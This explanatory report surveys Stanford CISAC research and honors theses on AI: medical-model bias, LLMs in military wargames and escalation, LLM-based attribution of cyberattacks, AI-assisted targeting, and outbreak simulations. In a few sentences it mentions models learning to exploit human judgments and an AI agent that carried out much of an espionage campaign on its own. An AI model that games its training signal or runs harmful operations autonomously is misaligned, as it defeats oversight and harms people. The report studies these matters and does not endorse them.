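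The team evaluated 22 models and left one out of the averages because it performed too badly. The OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged 91 percent on diagnosis and 92 percent on treatment, but only 48 percent on triage and 46 percent on documentation. The low scores partly reflect disagreement among the experts. The evidence of bias is harder to dismiss, because the models answered monitoring questions correctly 81 percent of the time for male patients and 71 percent for female patients, although the patient's gender had no bearing on the correct answer. One model adapted for medicine did well on existing medical tests but no better on MENTAT than the general model it was based on, so exam results are a poor guide to how a model would do in a clinic.

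### Introduction to AI Safety

Lamparth created the course "Introduction to AI Safety" and first taught it in spring 2024. Stanford listed it under both computer science (CS 120) and science, technology and society (STS 10). He said in CISAC's *Fellowship Spotlight* that the double listing brought in students with a wide range of opinions.

Students in the course study why it is hard to make AI systems do what people intend. They read papers on security problems that come from how developers train models, and on methods for teaching models human preferences. They also discuss what responsible AI would look like and what risks more advanced systems might bring. Lamparth taught the course again in autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, according to Stanford University, and added "Introduction to AI Governance" in winter 2025. The course offered students with little background in machine learning some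 of the technical grounding that CISAC's own programs do not require.

### Can military planners use language models responsibly?

In 2024, Lamparth told CISAC that "there is no way to responsibly integrate LLMs [large language models] into strategic planning" in the foreseeable future. He also ruled out automated military decisions. His reason was that training can make a behavior more likely but cannot guarantee it.

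This goes further than his experiments, which support keeping models away from decisions about force and show that the models he tested were poor substitutes for human players. But "strategic planning" also includes summarizing reports and listing options for an officer to check. Human advisers offer no guarantees either, so the lack of a guarantee can't by itself rule out every use. Lamparth and his co-authors wrote in the wargame paper that models could let governments test many more scenarios and ways to avoid accidental escalation. Rivera and colleagues gave the best argument against even limited uses when they warned that busy officials may come to follow a model's advice with little thought.

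The wargame was also limited to one crisis, with American officials as the players. One model wrote all six parts in each discussion, which may explain some of the harmony and the failure to portray pacifists. The researchers left open whether giving each player a separate model would work better.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue for military use of language models because models can process more information than people and run many more simulations, and because governments will adopt them anyway. They repeated the conflict-free scenario from the escalation study with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by up to 48 percent. Adding a short instruction to think about de-escalation cut it by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear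 strikes. They concluded that calls to restrict such uses were premature.

Elbaum and Panter showed that some of the escalation was easy to prevent. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that always gave in would score very well, and their result does not show that the model made good decisions. The result also fits Lamparth's concern about wording, because if a sentence or two can halve escalation, a careless or hostile sentence could plausibly increase it.

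Every model in these military experiments dates from 2024 or earlier, and current systems are far more capable, so the specific results for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o are weak evidence about what a model would do in a crisis today. The code and materials for the Taiwan game are public, so researchers could rerun it with current models and compare them with the same 48 human teams.

In 2026, Lamparth told the Hoover Institution that modern AI agents are very different from the early ChatGPT and are strong in code and mathematics, where people can check the answer. He still considers AI weak at military decision-making, because there is no clear right answer to train on. Developers have to rely on human judgments, which are hard to define precisely and which a model can learn to exploit. This argument is better than the one from 2024 because it explains why progress in mathematics might not carry over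 to a crisis. It is still a prediction, and it doesn't rule out using a model to help planners with work they can verify.

### The move to the Hoover Institution

Lamparth became a research fellow at the Hoover Institution on September 1, 2025, as Lamparth (2025) announced on social media. He also joined the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, which Kochenderfer directs, and kept his affiliation with the Center for AI Safety.

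He already had colleagues at Hoover. Jacquelyn Schneider and Jacob Ganz of its wargaming initiative co-wrote the Taiwan study with him, along with Oriana Skylar Mastro and Harold Trinkunas of CISAC and Anthony Corso of the Center for AI Safety. A computer scientist working alone would have had trouble designing a believable crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and even more trouble finding 214 national security experts to play it. Schneider also worked on the escalation study. Two of its three lead authors, Gabriel Mukobi and Anka Reuel, were Stanford computer science students. Reuel had co-written research on backdoors with Lamparth before he came to CISAC.

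## Undergraduate theses on AI since 2024

CISAC's honors students took up AI later than its fellows did. None of the twelve theses CISAC listed for 2022 has AI in its title. The closest are Kai Kato's thesis on whether states could use ransomware to coerce each other and Theo Velaise's on Chinese military technology. None of the seven listed for 2023 is about AI either.

Two of the honors program's six graduates in 2024 wrote theses about AI, according to CISAC. Marianne Lu, an international relations major, compared American and Chinese perceptions of the two countries' competition over AI and won the William J. Perry Prize. Kyla Guru, who studied computer science and international relations, wrote *ChatAPT*, a more technical thesis about using language models to identify who carried out a cyberattack.

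### Kyla Guru on attributing cyberattacks

The "APT" in Guru's title stands for "advanced persistent threat," the security industry's term for a skilled and well-funded hacking group. States fund or run most of these groups. Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer (2025) present a shorter version of the thesis in *On Technique Identification and Threat-Actor Attribution using LLMs and Embedding Models*. They point out that slow attribution hinders diplomacy. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, NATO and EU members did not promptly condemn China's use of contract hackers because their independent investigations took too long.

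Hackers can easily change their internet addresses or rewrite their code, but changing how they work is harder. Analysts therefore look for a group's usual techniques, such as the way it steals passwords. MITRE, an American nonprofit, keeps a public catalog of these techniques called ATT&CK. The catalog also has a page for each known group, which lists the techniques analysts have found it using and cites the incident reports they relied on.

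Guru and her co-authors tried two ways of finding the techniques in a report automatically. In the first, they gave GPT-4 the report and the group's name and asked for the most important techniques by catalog number. In the second, they split each report into three-line pieces and used an embedding model to match each piece to the technique with the closest definition. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

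To measure accuracy, they compared the results with MITRE's lists using Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score is the number of techniques on both lists divided by the number on either list. Two lists of ten techniques that share five score 5/15, or 0.33. GPT-4 averaged 0.39 and the embedding method 0.18. Listing every technique in the catalog for every group would score about 0.07.

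GPT-4 missed 41 percent of MITRE's techniques on average, and about 66 percent of the techniques it listed were not on MITRE's list for that group. Some of the extra techniques may be real ones the analysts left out. But because the prompt named the group, GPT-4's answers could also have come from facts about the group in its training data instead of from the report.

Guru and colleagues describe GPT-4's hallucination rate as low because fewer than 1 percent of its answers were techniques that do not exist in the catalog. This definition is narrow because it excludes answers that are real techniques but do not appear in the report. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how distinctive hacking groups' behavior is, includes a small test of GPT-4 on similar reports, in which the model frequently produced false techniques.

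Guru and her co-authors then sought to name the group behind a report. They collected 727 documents on 29 well-documented groups and used the embedding method to calculate each technique's share in each group's past reports. For a new report, the program multiplies each technique's share in that report by its share in a group's past reports, adds the products to get the group's score, and ranks the 29 groups by score.

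Random guessing would rank the correct group 15th on average. The model ranked it at 10.7 when it treated all groups as equally likely, and at 7.75 when it accounted for how common each group was. Refining the technique definitions lowered the average to 7.55.

Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer's conference summary of the work, *End-to-End Framework using LLMs for Technique Identification and Threat-Actor Attribution*, credits much of the improvement to adding a human analyst who knows which groups are active. But in the 2025 paper, the "expert" information was how often each group appeared in the training data. This information accounted for about three of the seven and a half places gained. A ranking by frequency alone would have been a tougher comparison than random guessing.

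An average rank between seventh and eighth could help an analyst narrow a list of suspects, but is far too weak to justify accusing a government. The model did worst on Lazarus Group and menuPass, which use a wide range of techniques that overlap with other groups'. Guru and her co-authors also concluded that such tools should support analysts rather than replace them.

Newer models probably do better at finding techniques. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), three language models identified techniques from automatic records of malware behavior with an F1 score of 0.71. F1 combines the share of answers that are right with the share of real techniques found. A Jaccard similarity of 0.39 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.56, although the two studies used different material. *MEvince* (2026), a paper on finding techniques in malware reports, cites Guru's paper.

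Guru now works on AI security full time. SANS, a cybersecurity training company, lists her as Model Cyber Safety Lead at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, where she builds systems to detect and prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) applied the same MITRE catalog to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They found that the number of techniques an attacker used did not reliably indicate how dangerous the attacker was. The most dangerous attacker, which had an AI agent carry out much of an espionage campaign by itself, used about as many techniques as many medium-risk attackers. The catalog has no entry for that kind of autonomy, so a method that relies on the catalog, as Guru's thesis did, could miss the most distinctive feature of such an attack.

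### Two projects planned for 2025

Two students in the 2024–25 class proposed theses on AI. CISAC published the titles at the start of the year and marked them as tentative, so they show only what the students planned to study.

Divya Ganesan, a political science major with a minor in computer science, planned to study how American AI companies trade off security against innovation. Her title paired "secure by design," the practice of building protection into a product from the start, with "enforcement." While working at the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, she began to ask whether companies could treat security as part of a product's value rather than an afterthought. The answer probably depends on whether customers can tell a secure AI system from an insecure one. If they can't, a company gains little from spending more on security, and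 the case for enforcement is stronger.

Michael Murray, an international relations major, wrote his thesis on AI in US bombing operations. His starting point was that the military gathers more intelligence than its analysts can process. It is therefore developing models that search drone footage, satellite images and intercepted communications and recommend targets. Murray wanted to know how the military could use these models safely and within international law. According to Georgia Tech (2026), which cites The Washington Post, AI later helped US forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran.

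Students could also write about AI and security elsewhere at Stanford. Tiana Lakhani of the international relations program won the 2025 Kennedy Prize for the best thesis in the social sciences with her thesis on North Korea's cyber operations and the role of AI, according to Stanford University's *Senior projects recognized with university prizes*.

### AI against disease outbreaks

Both 2026 theses on AI began with a different topic. According to CISAC, Taeil Matthew Kim, a biology major, first planned to write about how science and technology, including AI, are changing the global order. His finished thesis, *Preventing the Proliferation of Bioweapons*, is about how well AI could limit an outbreak after an attack.

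Kim simulated outbreaks of five pathogens under four conditions: no AI, AI at the patient level, AI at the health-system level, and both combined. Patient-level AI influenced individual decisions such as whether to seek care, while system-level AI improved detection and changed how the disease spread through the population. According to the abstract CISAC published, each type substantially reduced infections and severe illness, and the combination reduced them most. For diseases with a short incubation period, only the combination had a meaningful effect, which was much larger than the two separate effects added together.

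A result like this can come from the ordinary mathematics of epidemics, without anything special about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each patient infects 2.5 other people and that two measures each cut infections by 40 percent. Either measure alone lowers the number to 1.5, so the outbreak keeps growing, but both together lower it to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out.

A simulation can compare policies under the same assumptions and show where they stop working, but it can't establish that the assumptions are true. Kim's model represents the effects of AI tools and doesn't test any actual tool. Its results depend on how quickly real systems would detect an outbreak and whether people would follow their advice. In the model, patient-level AI did most to reduce transmission and system-level AI did most to reduce severity. This needs explaining because Kim defined the system-level tools partly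 by their effect on transmission.

Beyond the simulation, Kim considers three ways to deter a biological attack: threatening punishment, discouraging groups from seeking the weapons, and denial, which means convincing attackers that they would fail. He concludes that "only deterrence by denial remains viable in the AI era," because governments struggle to identify the attacker and because AI makes the weapons easier to develop.

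Those are good reasons to rely less on punishment and discouragement, but they don't rule either out. A state might hold back even if it saw only a moderate chance of being caught, since the retaliation could be severe. Even if AI supplies some of the missing expertise, attackers still need materials and practical laboratory skill, so access controls can continue to discourage them.

Denial deters only people who know about the defenses and care how many people fall ill. A group that wants to cause panic might be satisfied with a small outbreak. Kim's simulation measures the size and severity of outbreaks, not what attackers believe. It therefore supports investment in public health, which would also help in natural epidemics, better than it supports a theory of deterrence.

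### Malicious groups and generative AI

Aylin Salahifar, an international relations major with a minor in data science, first proposed a thesis on Syria after Assad, including Islamic State prisoners and the illegal drug trade. She still wrote about non-state groups in the finished thesis, but changed the subject to AI. CISAC gives only the thesis's title, *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Non-State Malicious Actor Operations*, and a subtitle about evidence for changing the direction of US AI policy.

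AI companies now publish some evidence on this subject. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic found that 69 percent of the banned accounts in their study used AI to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5 percent used it to move through a network they had already entered. The share of accounts the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year studied to 56 percent in the second. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of misuse, including influence operations and fraud.

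These reports are valuable because outsiders rarely see how attackers use a model. But they cover only people one company caught, and the 832 accounts are a subset its investigators chose because they had enough detail. Better detection may also explain some of the rise in risk. A case for changing US policy would also need evidence from other companies and from victims.

### Human control of AI-assisted targeting

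Alexander Chasun, who is studying data science and social systems, proposed the only AI thesis in the 2026–27 class. According to CISAC, Chasun plans a controlled experiment on how people use AI recommendations when they select military targets. Armed forces often respond to concerns about such systems by keeping a "human in the loop" who must approve each strike, but this protects civilians only if that person notices the system's mistakes.

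Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, even despite signs that it is wrong. Time pressure could make it worse. According to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the US Air Force wants AI to help it hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave an average of less than four seconds per strike decision. Many teams could work at once, so each officer might have longer, but probably not long enough to review the evidence thoroughly.

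A "responsibility gap" exists when a system contributes to a wrongful death and nobody can fairly be blamed. The officer may have had too little time to check the system's recommendation. The Prindle Institute, an ethics center, notes that it is also difficult to blame the people who built or authorized the system, because investigators have to trace decisions made long before the strike and far from it.

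Chasun hopes to measure this gap as people make their choices. An experiment could show how often participants approve a bad recommendation, how long they spend checking it and how responsible they feel afterward. Such data can inform but not settle the moral and legal question of who should bear the blame. The choice of participants will also matter, because students in a laboratory lack an officer's training and legal duties. Experienced participants like those in Lamparth's wargame, however, are harder to recruit.

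### How common AI projects are

The table counts a project only if its title names AI or a type of AI, such as language models.

| Class | Students | AI projects | Who wrote or proposed them | Titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 12 | 0 | – | Final |
| 2022–23 | 7 | 0 | – | Final |
| 2023–24 | 6 | 2 | Guru, Lu | Final |
| 2024–25 | 13 | 2 | Ganesan, Murray | Tentative |
| 2025–26 | 8 | 2 | Kim, Salahifar | Final |
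| 2026–27 | 12 | 1 | Chasun | Tentative |

CISAC gives the size of its 2024–25 class as both eleven and thirteen, but it profiles thirteen students. Seven of the 39 projects since 2023–24, or 18 percent, are about AI, almost the same share as among recent fellows.

The count leaves out theses on several related subjects. In 2024–25, Zhenwei Gao proposed a thesis on UN negotiations over cyberspace, and Emma Barrosa proposed one on how wargame design affects players. The 2026–27 class has projects on defense technology in South Korea and Ukraine and on American and European efforts to depend less on Chinese digital technology. Some of these may discuss AI at length.

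Tentative titles are an unreliable guide to final thesis topics. All eight students in the 2025–26 class changed their titles during the year, and none of the original titles was about AI. Raina Talwar Bhatia of the 2024–25 class proposed a thesis on laboratory safety in India and won a university medal for one on a bacterial disease in Brazil. The figures for 2024–25 and 2026–27 could therefore be too high or too low.

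### The advisers

Most advisers on these projects work on policy. Andrew Grotto advised both 2024 theses, and the economist Scott Rozelle co-advised Lu's. Colin Kahl and Abby Fanlo advise Chasun. CISAC also listed Kahl as an adviser to Kim, alongside the bioengineer Drew Endy and the physicist Norbert Holtkamp. Herbert Lin and David Cohen advised Murray. CISAC named Russell Berman as Salahifar's adviser, but the thesis topic was still Syria at the time.

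Ganesan's adviser, Zakir Durumeric, is a computer scientist, but only Guru's project clearly involved experiments on language models. CISAC's *Kyla Guru*, a profile from early in the project, names only Grotto as her adviser and describes a thesis on the "technical, policy, and ethical considerations" of using machine learning for attribution. By graduation she also had Gaute Friis, Robert Moss and Mykel Kochenderfer as advisers, and the paper she wrote with Moss and Kochenderfer is almost entirely technical.

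Guru also thanks Cameron Tracy, who taught the CISAC honors seminar with the late Rodney Ewing, for revisions to the thesis. She credits Ewing with shaping her approach to research.
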